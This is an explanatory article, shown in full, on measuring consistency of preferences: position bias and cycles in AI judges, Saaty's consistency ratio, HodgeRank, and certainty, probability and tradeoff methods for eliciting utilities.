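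Position bias was a large part of the problem. Swapping the order of the responses reversed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences on more than 96% of instructions. When a judge mostly follows position, averaging the two orders leaves probabilities near 50%, so tiny differences decide which response counts as preferred. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were much more stable under order swaps. Compared with showing each pair in one random order, averaging both orders gave GPT-4-Turbo 17% to 44% fewer non-transitive cases but gave GPT-3.5-Turbo slightly more.

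Some of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles remained even when all three preferences held after the swap. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge applies different criteria to different pairs, as in rock-paper-scissors. It may instead have a slight, arbitrary leaning on each of three close pairs. At temperature 0 such leanings would mostly recur, so running the judge again wouldn't distinguish the two explanations. The direction test might. If the responses are labelled by length, a rule that trades accuracy against length should produce more cycles in one direction than the other, while arbitrary leanings should produce about the same number in each.

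Changing the prompt had mixed effects. A checklist reduced non-transitive cases slightly. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but increased non-transitivity, and allowing ties increased both.

These rates probably overstate the problem for current judges. Lukassen and colleagues found much smaller position effects in models from 2026 than in GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, so cycles caused by position should be rarer. Cycles caused by changing criteria may not have declined as quickly.

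Across all instructions, the cycles largely averaged out. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge and both orders averaged, the overall win rates of 20 models contained no cycles, but they still didn't fit a single set of scores. As a contestant, GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. If each model had a single score, GPT-4-Turbo would also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

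Small departures like this matter because AlpacaEval ranks models by their win rate against one fixed opponent. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the opponent in turn, only 20% of models kept the same rank. After a correction for response length, comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley-Terry scores raised the rank correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%.

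## Consistency ratios and other graded measures

Counting cycles ignores how strongly an annotator prefers one response to another. Suppose someone says that A is three times as good as B, B three times as good as C, and A only three times as good as C. The order is transitive, but the strengths are inconsistent, because the first two answers imply that A is nine times as good as C.

The best-known measure of this kind of inconsistency comes from the analytic hierarchy process, a method Thomas Saaty published in 1977 for weighing criteria and options. People compare items in pairs on a scale from 1 to 9, where 1 means equal, 3 moderately better, 5 strongly, 7 very strongly and 9 extremely.

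### Calculating the ratio

The analyst puts the answers in a matrix, where each entry is how many times better the row's item is than the column's:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

If the answers were perfectly consistent, every entry would be the ratio of two items' weights. Multiplying the matrix by these weights would return the same weights, each 3 times as large because there are three items. No weights do this for the matrix above, but weights of 58%, 28% and 14% all grow by the same factor, 3.136. This factor is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, λ. It equals the number of items, n, when the answers are perfectly consistent, and is larger otherwise. For three items,

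λ = 1 + t^(1/3) + t^(−1/3),

where t is the strength of A over C implied by the other two answers, divided by the stated strength. Here t = 9/3 = 3.

The consistency index is (λ − n)/(n − 1), which here is 0.068. Saaty compared it with the random index, the average consistency index of matrices filled with random answers. *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices* (Obata and Shiraishi, 2026) lists random index values of 0.58 for three items, 0.90 for four and 1.12 for five. The consistency ratio is the consistency index divided by the random index, which here is 0.068/0.58 = 0.12.

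Saaty's cut-off is 0.1, so these answers fail. In the next table, A over B and B over C stay at 3, and only the third answer varies.

| A over C | t | λ | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 3.039 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 3.074 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.136 | 0.12 |
| 1/3 | 27 | 4.333 | 1.15 |

Only the last row is a cycle, so the other four would get a perfect transitivity satisfaction rate. A set of three answers passes the 0.1 cut-off if the strength of A over C implied by the other two answers is within a factor of about 2.8 of the stated strength.

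### Why 0.1?

Saaty first applied the 0.1 limit to the consistency index itself, and Obata and Shiraishi note that the limit had no theoretical basis. According to Comparion's *Inconsistency Ratio*, a guide to software that uses the method, Saaty reasoned that people should be about ten times more consistent than inconsistent, with some room to learn new things. Koczkodaj (1993), in *A New Definition of Consistency of Pairwise Comparisons*, objected to relying on a round number. Decision Lens' *What is the impact of inconsistency* recommends stricter limits for small sets, 0.05 for three items and 0.09 for four.

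One way to judge a cut-off is to see how often random answers pass it. Three comparisons on Saaty's scale have 17³ = 4,913 possible sets of answers, and 1,087 of them (22%) have a ratio of 0.1 or less. With a cut-off of 0.05, 16% still pass. A low ratio on three items is therefore weak evidence that someone was paying attention.

Random answers are less likely to pass a consistency test when there are more items. With three items, 1.7% of possible matrices are perfectly consistent, but with four, only 343 of about 24 million are. *Inconsistency in the analytic hierarchy process under data uncertainties* (2026) proposes choosing the highest cut-off at which fewer than one person in the group would be expected to pass if everyone answered at random. On Saaty's scale, no cut-off meets this condition for three items once the group has 58 people, because even a cut-off of zero would let one person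 through on average.

Comparion defends the ratio by comparing it to body temperature. A normal temperature doesn't prove that someone is healthy, but a high one shows that something is wrong, and Comparion counts a ratio of 0.4 or 0.5 as high. The comparison is a sensible reason to treat 0.09 and 0.12 as nearly the same result, but the scale itself can push the ratio to 0.4 or 0.5.

### A scale that stops at 9

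If someone says that A is 9 times as good as B and B is 9 times as good as C, then to be consistent they would have to say that A is 81 times as good as C. The highest available answer is 9, which gives a consistency ratio of 0.48. Someone who answers 5 to both questions, meaning a strong preference, also fails whatever they say about A and C, because their answers imply 25 and even a third answer of 9 gives a ratio of 0.101.

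Pascoe (2022), in *A Simplified Algorithm for Dealing with Inconsistencies Using the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, cites a study that found overuse of extreme answers was a main cause of inconsistency. Analysts can reduce the problem by not comparing very different items, but people running annotation projects rarely know in advance how much responses will differ. Annotation scales also have a maximum rating. In HelpSteer2-Preference, an annotator who found A much better than B, and B much better than C, could choose nothing stronger than "much better" for A over C.

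### A cycle that passes

The ratio summarises the whole matrix, so it can be low even when three of the answers form a cycle. Suppose an annotator compares five responses and says that A is twice as good as B, B twice as good as C, and C twice as good as A. On their own, these answers have a ratio of 0.43. If the annotator calls every other pair equal, λ is 5.31 and the ratio for all five responses is 0.07. The annotator therefore passes a test that the transitive answers in the first example fail.

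Koczkodaj's related complaint was that an eigenvalue doesn't show which answer caused the inconsistency. For each triple, he calculates the smallest proportional change to one answer that would make all three consistent. Each answer gets the largest value of any triple it belongs to. In the cycle above, one answer would have to fall from 2 to 1/4, so all three answers get a value of 0.875, however consistent the other answers are.

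Averaging has an advantage when annotators judge different numbers of items. Obata and Shiraishi favour an index that averages t + 1/t − 2 over all triples, because its value for a set of items is the average of its values with each item left out in turn. But this index also fails to reveal the cycle, since the five responses score 0.91, better than the 1.33 for the transitive answers of 3, 3 and 3.

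### Pass rates in online surveys

The analytic hierarchy process was designed for decision makers who can reconsider their answers, but researchers also use it in online surveys where nobody discusses respondents' answers with them. Pascoe analysed a survey in which 1,414 coastal residents of New South Wales compared four parts of the coast, such as beaches and estuaries, in all six pairs. Only about 45% were consistent enough to pass a cut-off on a related index equivalent to Saaty's.

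Even this figure overstates respondents' consistency. About 20% of them chose "equal" every time, which counts as perfectly consistent. Some may have meant it, but it is also the easiest way to finish a survey. Without them, the pass rate is about 31% (25 of the remaining 80 percentage points).

Pascoe lists earlier surveys with pass rates from 25% to 72%, but their cut-offs differed. In one, 25% of respondents met the standard limit of 0.1, and in another, 67% met a looser limit of 0.2. Pascoe reports that only 26% met a limit of 0.3 in *Preferences for colorectal cancer screening techniques and intention to attend*, a web survey of Dutch adults aged 55 to 75 by Hummel, Steuten and colleagues. The survey's analysis included 167 people. Professional knowledge does not ensure consistency. In *Examining the differences between information professional groups in perceiving information ethics*,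 17 of 52 specialists exceeded 0.1.

### Asking people to revise their answers

Prompting people to revise inconsistent answers can produce much higher pass rates. In *Lessons learned from a study based on the AHP method* (Guillén-Mena, Quesada-Molina and colleagues, 2023), experts weighed 35 indicators of sustainable neighbourhoods. The software displayed the consistency ratio and the three most inconsistent answers, which the experts could change before submitting. Only 9 of 89 responses still had a ratio above 0.1. But researchers guided the experts through the survey and told them how to correct inconsistencies, so this was closer to facilitated elicitation than to crowd work.

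The ratio may also improve when the answers get worse. Pascoe reports that in earlier work with stakeholder groups, some people suspected the analyst was pushing them toward a particular result and refused to change their answers. Others took offence at being called inconsistent. Some who did revise treated the ratio as a score to improve and moved their answers toward "equal".

Annotators can lower the ratio by reporting weaker preferences, without resolving the inconsistency. Someone who changes the strengths of A over B, B over C and A over C from 3 to 2 lowers the ratio from 0.12 to 0.05, but the first two judgments now imply a strength of 4 for A over C, and the stated strength is 2. An annotation company that paid for low ratios would encourage this.

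Koczkodaj foresaw a "race for total consistency" and suggested limiting revisions. With four items, for example, a person might change at most three of the six answers, by no more than three points in total. Saaty (2001), in *Decision-Making with the AHP*, also opposed forcing answers to be consistent, arguing that judgment is approximate, that small forced corrections can distort the weights, and that changes should be voluntary and plausible. This rebuts the charge that the method demands perfect consistency, but voluntary revision depends on people caring about the result. Respondents in a long survey may just want to finish, and *Analytic Hierarchy Process for Survey* warns that repeated requests to change answers are likely to tire them.

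### Missing comparisons

Most annotators judge only some of the possible pairs. *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices* (Ágoston and Csató, 2021) extends the ratio to such data by filling the gaps with the values that make λ as small as possible. In one of its examples, a person says that A is twice as good as B, B twice as good as C, C twice as good as D, and A four times as good as D. The first three answers imply that A is eight times as good as D, so they contradict the fourth even though two of the six pairs are missing.

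Filling in missing comparisons favourably also lowers the index for random answers. Ágoston and Csató found that the random index falls almost linearly as the number of missing comparisons rises, so the usual values would let too many people pass. If the comparisons form a single chain, such as A with B, B with C and C with D, no answer can contradict another, except through the limits of the scale.

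### HodgeRank

The consistency ratio requires people to state how strongly they prefer one item to another as a ratio, which annotators rarely do. HodgeRank works with plain choices or simple grades, even when some pairs are missing. *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) describes how HodgeRank divides the answers into a part that fits a single set of scores and a part that consists of cycles.

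Suppose "much better" counts as 2 and "slightly better" as 1. An annotator finds A much better than B, B much better than C, and A only slightly better than C. HodgeRank assigns the scores whose differences fit these answers with the least total squared error. When every pair has been compared, an item's score is the sum of its results divided by the number of items. A's score is (2 + 1)/3 = 1, B's is (−2 + 2)/3 = 0, and C's is (−2 − 1)/3 = −1.

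| Pair | Answer | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C over A | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The cyclic part has the same strength on every pair, as if A beat B, B beat C and C beat A by one point each. The squared answers add up to 9, with 6 from the ranking part and 3 from the cyclic part. So one third of the variation is cyclic, even though the annotator's order is transitive.

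For plain choices, where every win counts as 1, a cyclic share above zero does not necessarily mean the answers are inconsistent. A perfect ranking of three responses is 11% cyclic, because no scores can put A one point above B, B one point above C, and A also one point above C. For six responses, the share is 22% for a perfect ranking and averages 67% for random answers.

Moving every answer toward "equal" doesn't make the answers look more consistent under HodgeRank. HodgeRank can also analyse Saaty's ratios, because taking logarithms turns them into differences. Answers of 3, 3 and 3 are 11% cyclic, as are answers of 2, 2 and 2.

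HodgeRank can also find cycles that contain no complete triple. Suppose an annotator picks A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A, but never compares A with C or B with D. The count of intransitive triples would be zero, but HodgeRank would classify the answers as entirely cyclic. If the annotator also compared A with C, either answer would create an intransitive triple.

A cycle in data pooled from many annotators may come from differences between them. Xu and colleagues' 2016 model therefore gives each annotator a personal deviation from the common scores and a bonus for one side of the screen, and treats the rest as noise. It assumes that only a few annotators depart from the common preferences. On three crowdsourced datasets, it predicted held-out choices better than plain HodgeRank.

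An annotator who deviates greatly from the common ranking can still be right. In one dataset, people judged which of two faces was older. The common ranking placed a 46-year-old as older than a 51-year-old, but one annotator whose ranking differed greatly from it got that pair right.

### The smallest number of changes

Another measure for plain choices is the smallest number of answers that would have to change to produce a valid ranking. It is often easier to interpret than a count of cycles. The dog in Kendall and Babington Smith's example produced five cycles, but changing two of its 15 choices would remove them all.

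Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, used this measure in SAGE, a test of AI judges that doesn't require known correct answers. It has 650 questions with six responses each. A judge compares all 15 pairs of responses in both orders and may declare ties, which gives 30 verdicts per question. In the easy set, the responses come from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so many pairs are probably close in quality.

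SAGE has two metrics, both computed from 30 verdicts on 15 pairs, with each pair judged in both orders. Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the order is swapped. Weak total order violation is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. Every pair that fails the swap needs at least one change, so the second metric is always at least 15 times the first.

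| Judge | Swap failures, easy set | Swap failures, hard set | Changes needed, hard set | Minimum from swap failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 4.08 | 3.75 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 6.70 | 6.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 8.87 | 8.60 |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% | 6.52 | 4.98 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent of 13 models, and every model did much worse on the hard set. The last two columns are nearly the same for the AI judges, so the second metric adds little to the first. The judges may still have produced cycles often, because when a judge gives opposite verdicts in the two orders, the best-fitting ranking can match either one, which may remove a cycle without contradicting any more verdicts. To measure transitivity separately, researchers would have to look at pairs whose verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped.

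The human figures come from 20 graduate students who judged a sample of 50 questions. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different students so that nobody could rely on memory. The 33.2% therefore combines disagreement between students with any position effect, and doesn't show how often one student would have changed an answer. Pooling the students' judgments may also explain why those judgments needed about 1.5 more changes than their swap failures required, because different rankings can produce cycles when combined, even if each is transitive.

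Even so, on the hard set, two different students were more likely to agree with each other than ten of the 13 AI judges were to agree with themselves after a swap. The students judged fewer questions and may have used ties differently, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

Feng and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to judges changing their criteria from one pair to the next. To test this, they had a judge write one set of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair. Swap failures fell by 16.1% and the number of changes needed fell by 11.0%. But a swap shows the judge the same two responses both times, so criteria that vary between pairs can't by themselves explain a swap failure. The written criteria may have made close verdicts less sensitive to position or chance.

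In this group of models, the more consistent judges also tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between swap failures and errors on RewardBench 2, which has known correct answers, was 0.89. Some relationship is inevitable because contradictory verdicts can't all be right, but a judge can also be consistently wrong.

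## Certainty equivalents, probability equivalents and direct ratings

A person can pass every check described so far and still answer differently when the question takes a different form. Decision analysts test for this by measuring the same preference in two or more ways. Many of their methods use gambles, because a choice between a gamble and a sure amount shows how much better one outcome is than another.

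### Three ways to measure one preference

In expected utility theory, a gamble is worth the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Take a gamble that pays 1,000 euros with probability p and nothing otherwise. The analyst can set the utility of nothing at 0 and that of 1,000 euros at 1, because the end points are as arbitrary as those of a temperature scale. The gamble is then worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. If someone finds 400 euros as good as this gamble, their utility for 400 euros is p.

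To find a certainty equivalent, the analyst fixes the gamble and varies the sure amount. For example, a hypothetical participant chooses an even chance of 1,000 euros or nothing over a sure 300 euros, but prefers a sure 500 euros to the gamble. The analyst narrows the range until the participant has no preference, which happens at 400 euros. The utility of 400 euros is therefore 0.5. Because the gamble pays 500 euros on average, the participant is risk-averse, which is consistent with expected utility theory.

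To find a probability equivalent, the analyst fixes the sure amount at 400 euros and varies the chance of winning 1,000. The participant settles on 60%, which gives 400 a utility of 0.6.

In a direct rating, the participant rates 400 euros at 65 on a scale where receiving nothing is 0 and receiving 1,000 euros is 100, with no gamble involved.

The first two answers contradict each other. If a sure 400 is as good as a 50% chance of 1,000 and also as good as a 60% chance, those two chances must be equally good, yet anyone who wants the money prefers 60%. This argument assumes only that the participant's preferences are transitive and that they prefer a higher chance of winning, so it doesn't depend on expected utility.

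The rating of 65 contradicts neither answer. Wakker and Deneffe (1996) point out in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* that expected utility theory does not link direct ratings to the utilities that explain choices between gambles. Any set of numbers that puts the outcomes in the right order could be an honest rating. The participant may mean that 400 euros would bring 65% of the pleasure of 1,000, and still be willing to gamble for the full 1,000.

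Ratings can still be related to choices. In *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference*, Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005) asked people to judge the strength of their preferences without any choice or risk, for example whether getting 10 dollars instead of nothing is a bigger improvement than getting 110 instead of 100. The resulting utilities did not differ significantly from those derived from choices between gambles. But comparing two improvements is a more precise task than putting a single number on a scale.

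### Evidence that the methods disagree

In *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) ran the test in two stages with the same people. They asked for a certainty equivalent and used the answer in a later probability question, or did the reverse. In the example above, the participant's 400 euros would become the sure amount in the second question, and a consistent person would answer 50%. They found serious discrepancies in all four experiments, which covered gains, losses and both sequences. The size of the discrepancies depended strongly on how the person had first responded to risk and on whether the question was about gains or losses.

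Random error was an obvious possible explanation, since few people can say exactly when two options become equally good. Hershey and Schoemaker showed that such errors can accumulate into a systematic bias, but that this bias would not have the pattern they observed.

People can also be consistent within each method but give answers that conflict between methods. Bruner (2009), in *Changing the Probability versus Changing the Reward*, gave people two lists of ten choices between a sure 5 dollars and a gamble. In one list, the chance of winning 10 dollars rose from 10% to 100%. In the other, the chance stayed at 50% and the prize rose from 2 to 20 dollars. A consistent person should switch to the gamble only once in each list. When the gambles appeared in ascending order, only 3% switched more than once on the first list and 9% on the second. Yet about 55% of participants responded either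 more or less strongly to one list than their answers to the other predicted.

The 55% figure depends on a particular formula for utility, and some of the mismatches probably come from the coarse steps in the lists. Once Bruner allowed for errors, the average attitude to risk did not differ significantly between the two lists. Even so, a low rate of contradictions within one list is weak evidence that a second list would give the same result for the same person.

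Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2007) made the most detailed comparison, in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk*. They paid 65 economics students in Murcia to attend five one-hour sessions, at least a week apart, with a different method in each. The students valued two states of poor health. One of them, state A, involved some problems with walking and self-care, moderate pain and moderate anxiety. The bad outcome in every gamble was immediate death.

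The table gives the median answers for 24 years in state A. The utilities follow from those medians if every year of life counts equally, with full health at 1 and death at 0.

| Method | What the students found equally good | Utility of state A |
|---|---|---|
| Probability equivalent | 24 years in A, or a 68% chance of 24 healthy years | 0.68 |
| Certainty equivalent | 27 years in A, or their earlier chance of 24 healthy years | 0.60 |
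| Value equivalent | 24 years in A, or their earlier chance of 28 healthy years | 0.79 |
| Probability lottery equivalent | A 35% chance of 24 years in A, or a 17% chance of 24 healthy years | 0.49 |
| Value lottery equivalent | A 35% chance of 24 years in A, or a 35% chance of 11 healthy years | 0.46 |

The second and third methods reused each student's own probability from the first session, so consistent students would have answered 24 years both times. The first three methods, which compare a gamble with a sure outcome, all gave higher utilities than the last two, which compare two gambles. Across both health states and three lengths of life, 44 of the 60 comparisons between methods showed significant differences, and the largest gap was 0.39.

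### Distorted chances

One proposed cause is that people don't take probabilities at face value. In prospect theory, a chance p of a gain has the weight

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Tversky and Kahneman (1992) found a median γ of 0.61 for gains. At that value, small chances have more weight than their probability. A chance of 1/3 has a weight of 34%, but 1/2 has a weight of only 42% and 2/3 only 51%.

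If people weight chances this way, their measured utilities will depend on which chances the analyst uses. Suppose the analyst wants to find the sure amount with a utility of 0.25. They could ask for the certainty equivalent of a 25% chance of 1,000 euros. Or, if they already know that 400 euros has a utility of 0.5, they could ask for the certainty equivalent of an even chance of 400 euros. Under expected utility, both answers must be the same. But someone with Tversky and Kahneman's weights, a utility that is a power of the amount, and a certainty equivalent of 400 euros for an even chance of 1,000 would name about 270 euros in the first case and 160 in the second.

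McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, listed this dependence on probability as a flaw of the conventional methods. They also objected to chaining, as in the second question, because an error in the 400 carries over into the 160 and may grow. Their alternative compares two gambles and doesn't build one question on the answer to another. The last two methods in the table also compare two gambles.

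Abdellaoui and colleagues tested the explanation with money. They measured certainty equivalents for gambles with a 1/3 chance of the better prize, where the weight is close to the true chance, and for gambles with a 2/3 chance, where it isn't. When they assumed expected utility, only the results for 2/3 differed significantly from their other measurements. Allowing for probability weighting removed the difference.

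However, distorted chances alone can't explain why the invented participant matched 400 euros with both 50% and 60%, because a 60% chance must get more weight than a 50% chance. Hershey and Schoemaker designed their test so that anyone whose choices fit a theory of this kind would answer consistently, but people's answers were inconsistent.

### Losses measured from the sure amount

Hershey and Schoemaker's preferred explanation is that the probability question changes what counts as a loss. The 400 euros stays fixed while the analyst varies the chance of winning, so the participant may start to think of the money as already theirs. They would then see the gamble as a chance to gain 600 euros or lose 400. If they are loss averse, meaning that losses hurt them more than equal gains please them, they will demand a better chance of winning. In the certainty question, the sure amount keeps changing,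 so the participant is less likely to think of it as already theirs.

Moderate loss aversion is enough to reconcile the two answers. Suppose 400 euros has a utility of 0.5 and losses count 1.5 times as much as gains. At a 60% chance of winning, the expected gain is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the expected loss is 1.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3. These are equal, so the participant is indifferent at 60% even though the utility is 0.5.

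Hershey and Schoemaker also considered several other explanations, which were anchoring on earlier numbers, extra attention to probabilities or prizes, strategic answers, regret, and attachment to what one already has. Each predicts some bias, but none could explain the full pattern alone.

The Murcia results partly fit the loss explanation. If loss aversion inflated the first answer of 68%, the gamble with that chance would be worth more than 24 years in state A, and students should have asked for more than that in the second session. Their median answer was 27 years.

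Researchers still dispute whether loss aversion is general enough to support such explanations. In *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023) report that several papers claim it depends on context and disappears when little money is at stake. They respond that those papers may define loss aversion in a way that mixes it with other effects.

Certainty may also matter in its own right. In *Uncertainty Equivalents*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2011) found that expected utility worked well for gambles far from certainty but failed near certainty for about 40% of participants. The two researchers strongly rejected prospect theory as the explanation. Harrison and Swarthout likewise concluded that the 1992 version of prospect theory would have to explain their data much better to be taken seriously. Bleichrodt and colleagues, by contrast, found that prospect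 theory fitted better than two models that treat sure outcomes differently from risky ones.

### The response scale

People may also give extra weight to the quantity they must state in their answer. Someone who must state a probability thinks harder about probabilities, and may therefore dislike the risk more. Researchers also use this idea to explain preference reversals, where people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other.

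The value equivalent in the Murcia study is a good test of this. It describes the same two options as the probability equivalent, a certain 24 years in state A and a chance of healthy years, but asks for a different quantity. In the first session, students gave the chance. In the fourth, they gave the number of healthy years, with the chance set at their own earlier answer. The sure outcome is the same, so loss aversion should affect both answers equally, and so should probability weighting.

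Yet the median was 28 years instead of 24. For state A, the answers were significantly too high at all three lengths of life. For state B, which was worse, the differences were marginal or absent. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest that the response scale may be the cause, since none of the theories they tested could account for the gap. The fixed order of the sessions is another possible cause, because students had at least three more weeks to think about the health states or get used to gambles involving their own lives.

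### The tradeoff method

Wakker and Deneffe's tradeoff method doesn't require knowing how people weight chances. Suppose a coin decides the prize. One option pays nothing on heads and 1,500 euros on tails, while the other pays 400 on heads and less than 1,500 on tails. The analyst varies the last amount until the participant finds the options equally good, say at 1,200. Raising the heads prize from 0 to 400 therefore makes up for lowering the tails prize from 1,500 to 1,200.

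The analyst then raises the prizes for heads, so that one option pays 400 on heads and 1,500 on tails, and the other pays 1,000 on heads and 1,200 on tails. If the participant is again indifferent, moving from 400 to 1,000 makes up for exactly the same loss. With h as the weight on heads, t as the weight on tails and u for utility,

h × (u(400) − u(0)) = t × (u(1,500) − u(1,200)) = h × (u(1,000) − u(400)).

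The h cancels out, so the utility of 400 euros must be 0.5, halfway between the utilities of 0 and 1,000 euros. If the participant prefers the second option, the step from 400 to 1,000 is worth more than the step from 0 to 400, and the utility of 400 is below 0.5. In prospect theory, an outcome's weight can depend on whether it is the better or the worse one, so tails always pays more than heads in this example to keep the weights the same throughout.

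Because the weights cancel, participants don't need to know the probabilities. Wakker and Deneffe had people choose between two operations without knowing which of two diseases they had. The new operation gave 2 years of life instead of 5 for one disease, but more years for the other. Starting from 6 years for the other disease, participants said how many years would make up for the loss, and each answer became the starting point for the next question. The average answers were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The steps between them are equal in utility, so if 6 years has a utility of 0 and 31.5 years a utility of 1, then 11.3, 17.0 and 23.1 years have utilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75.

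| Utility from tradeoffs | Average years | Certainty equivalent with the same utility | Probability equivalent of those years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.3 | 10.1 years | 53.5% |
| 0.50 | 17.0 | 15.2 years | 69.8% |
| 0.75 | 23.1 | 21.4 years | 87.5% |

Under expected utility, the certainty equivalents would match the years beside them, and the probabilities would be 25%, 50% and 75%. The certainty equivalents were slightly but significantly too low. The probability equivalents were much too high, and 14 of the 20 people who answered those questions gave answers above the prediction on all three. In a second experiment with money, the certainty equivalents agreed with the tradeoffs, but the probability equivalents were again too high, at 36%, 56% and 79%.

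The method requires participants to compare two gambles, which is harder than comparing a gamble with a sure thing. Its questions are also chained, so McCord and de Neufville's objection applies. Wakker and Deneffe excluded 13 of the 54 people in the first experiment, mostly because their answers were incomplete or implied that fewer years were better, or because no length of life could make them indifferent on the last question. An analyst can check for accumulated errors by repeating the sequence with a different loss, such as 2 years to 0 instead of 5 to 2. If the first step again runs from 6 to 11.3 years, the later steps should match too.

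### Correcting the answers

Analysts who already have ordinary certainty and probability equivalents can try to correct them afterwards. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, proposed this for cases where nobody can go back to the person and resolve the contradiction. The corrected certainty equivalent is simply the weight of the chance, w(p). For a probability equivalent, the sure amount is the starting point, so the gamble offers a gain of 1 − u and a loss of u. Setting the weighted gain equal to the weighted loss gives

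u = w(p) / (w(p) + λ × v(1 − p)),

where λ is the degree of loss aversion and v is the weight of a chance of losing. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were 2.25 for λ and 0.69 for the γ in v.

For the invented participant, the correction lowers the certainty-based utility from 0.5 to 0.42 and the probability-based one from 0.6 to 0.35. The gap shrinks only from 0.10 to 0.07, and the certainty-based utility is now the higher of the two. With these parameters, someone whose certainty equivalent is 400 euros would ask for a 70% chance. The participant asked for 60%, so they are less averse to losses than the correction assumes.

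Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker found in their own experiment that these standard parameters removed the systematic gap between the two methods. The standard correction worked less well in the later Murcia study, where it reduced the number of significant differences from 44 to 33 out of 60. It also usually left the certainty-based utility higher than the probability-based one, as in the invented case. Parameters estimated from the students' own answers reduced the number of significant differences to 15. Some of that improvement was inevitable, because the researchers fitted four parameters to only five answers per person.

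The standard correction also has mixed results on Wakker and Deneffe's averages. It converts probability equivalents of 53.5%, 69.8% and 87.5% to utilities of 0.31, 0.42 and 0.61, while the tradeoff values are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. The first two corrected utilities are much closer to the tradeoff values than the uncorrected answers were, but the third is about as far below 0.75 as the uncorrected answer was above it.

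The correction is safer for averages than for individuals. In the Murcia study, loss aversion varied by about 1.5 across the middle half of students, so applying a single value of 2.25 to everyone would correct some people far too much and others too little.

### Health states

Medical researchers use these methods to decide how much a year in poor health is worth compared with a healthy year. Their standard gamble is a probability equivalent with death as the bad outcome. In a time trade-off, people say how many healthy years would be as good as a longer life in poor health. On a rating scale, they place the health state between death and full health.

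The three methods differ in what they ask people to give up. A standard gamble asks them to risk death, so loss aversion can make the state look better than it is. A time trade-off has no risk but depends on how people value later years. Someone who finds 28 healthy years as good as 38 years in the poor state appears to value that state at 28/38, or 0.74. If later years count for less, as they did for the Murcia students, the value is higher. With the curve fitted to their answers for 38 years, it would be 0.82. A direct rating requires no sacrifice, and Wakker and Deneffe note that such ratings seem more sensitive to wording and setting.

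These differences can change a medical decision. Bleichrodt and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the value of the same health state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80, depending on the procedure. Ten years in that state are therefore worth between 4.8 and 8 healthy years. A patient who could instead have a treatment that offers six healthy years should accept it under the lowest value and refuse it under the highest.

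### Interpreting a gap

A gap in one person's answers may be noise, so an analyst should first repeat one of the questions. If the hypothetical participant answers 52% the second time, the original 10-point gap could easily be noise. If they keep answering about 60% to the probability question and 400 euros to the certainty question, the method is affecting the answer. Carelessness is a poor explanation when most people deviate in the same direction, because careless people would have no reason to share a bias.

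Even then, the analyst doesn't know which number is right. Bleichrodt and colleagues acknowledge that there is no gold standard for utility, and that a theory which reconciles the methods may still not describe what people prefer. They advise checking first whether the gap changes the recommendation. If the participant must choose between a sure 400 euros and an 80% chance of 1,000, the gamble is better whether the 400 euros has a utility of 0.5 or 0.6. If the chance is 55%, the gamble is better only at 0.5. The analyst then has to resolve the contradiction with the participant, which they consider the best solution whenever possible.

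### Annotators judging text

Annotation projects could ask about gambles too. An annotator could choose between getting response B for certain and a 60% chance of the better response A, with the worse response C otherwise. But each measurement would take several choices. If each choice halves the range of possible chances, five choices narrow it to about 3 percentage points. The annotator would also have to reason about probabilities, which the task doesn't otherwise involve. Crowd workers would get far less training than the Murcia students, who took practice questions home and had to explain their answers before each session. Even with that training, the researchers had to exclude 19 of the 65 students from the analysis of the worse health state, because those students' choices implied that they didn't always want to live longer.

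Comparing the sizes of two improvements is more practical because it requires no gambles. After an annotator has ranked three responses, the project can ask whether A is a bigger improvement over B than B is over C. An annotator who called A slightly better than B, and B much better than C, should say that the second difference is larger. This adds one question and provides another check on the graded answers, but the annotator must have judged three responses to the same request.

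Projects can also borrow the two-stage design. Software can build the second question from the annotator's first answer and show it in a later session, when the annotator is less likely to remember that answer. Half of the annotators should get the questions in the opposite order, which the Murcia study did not do.

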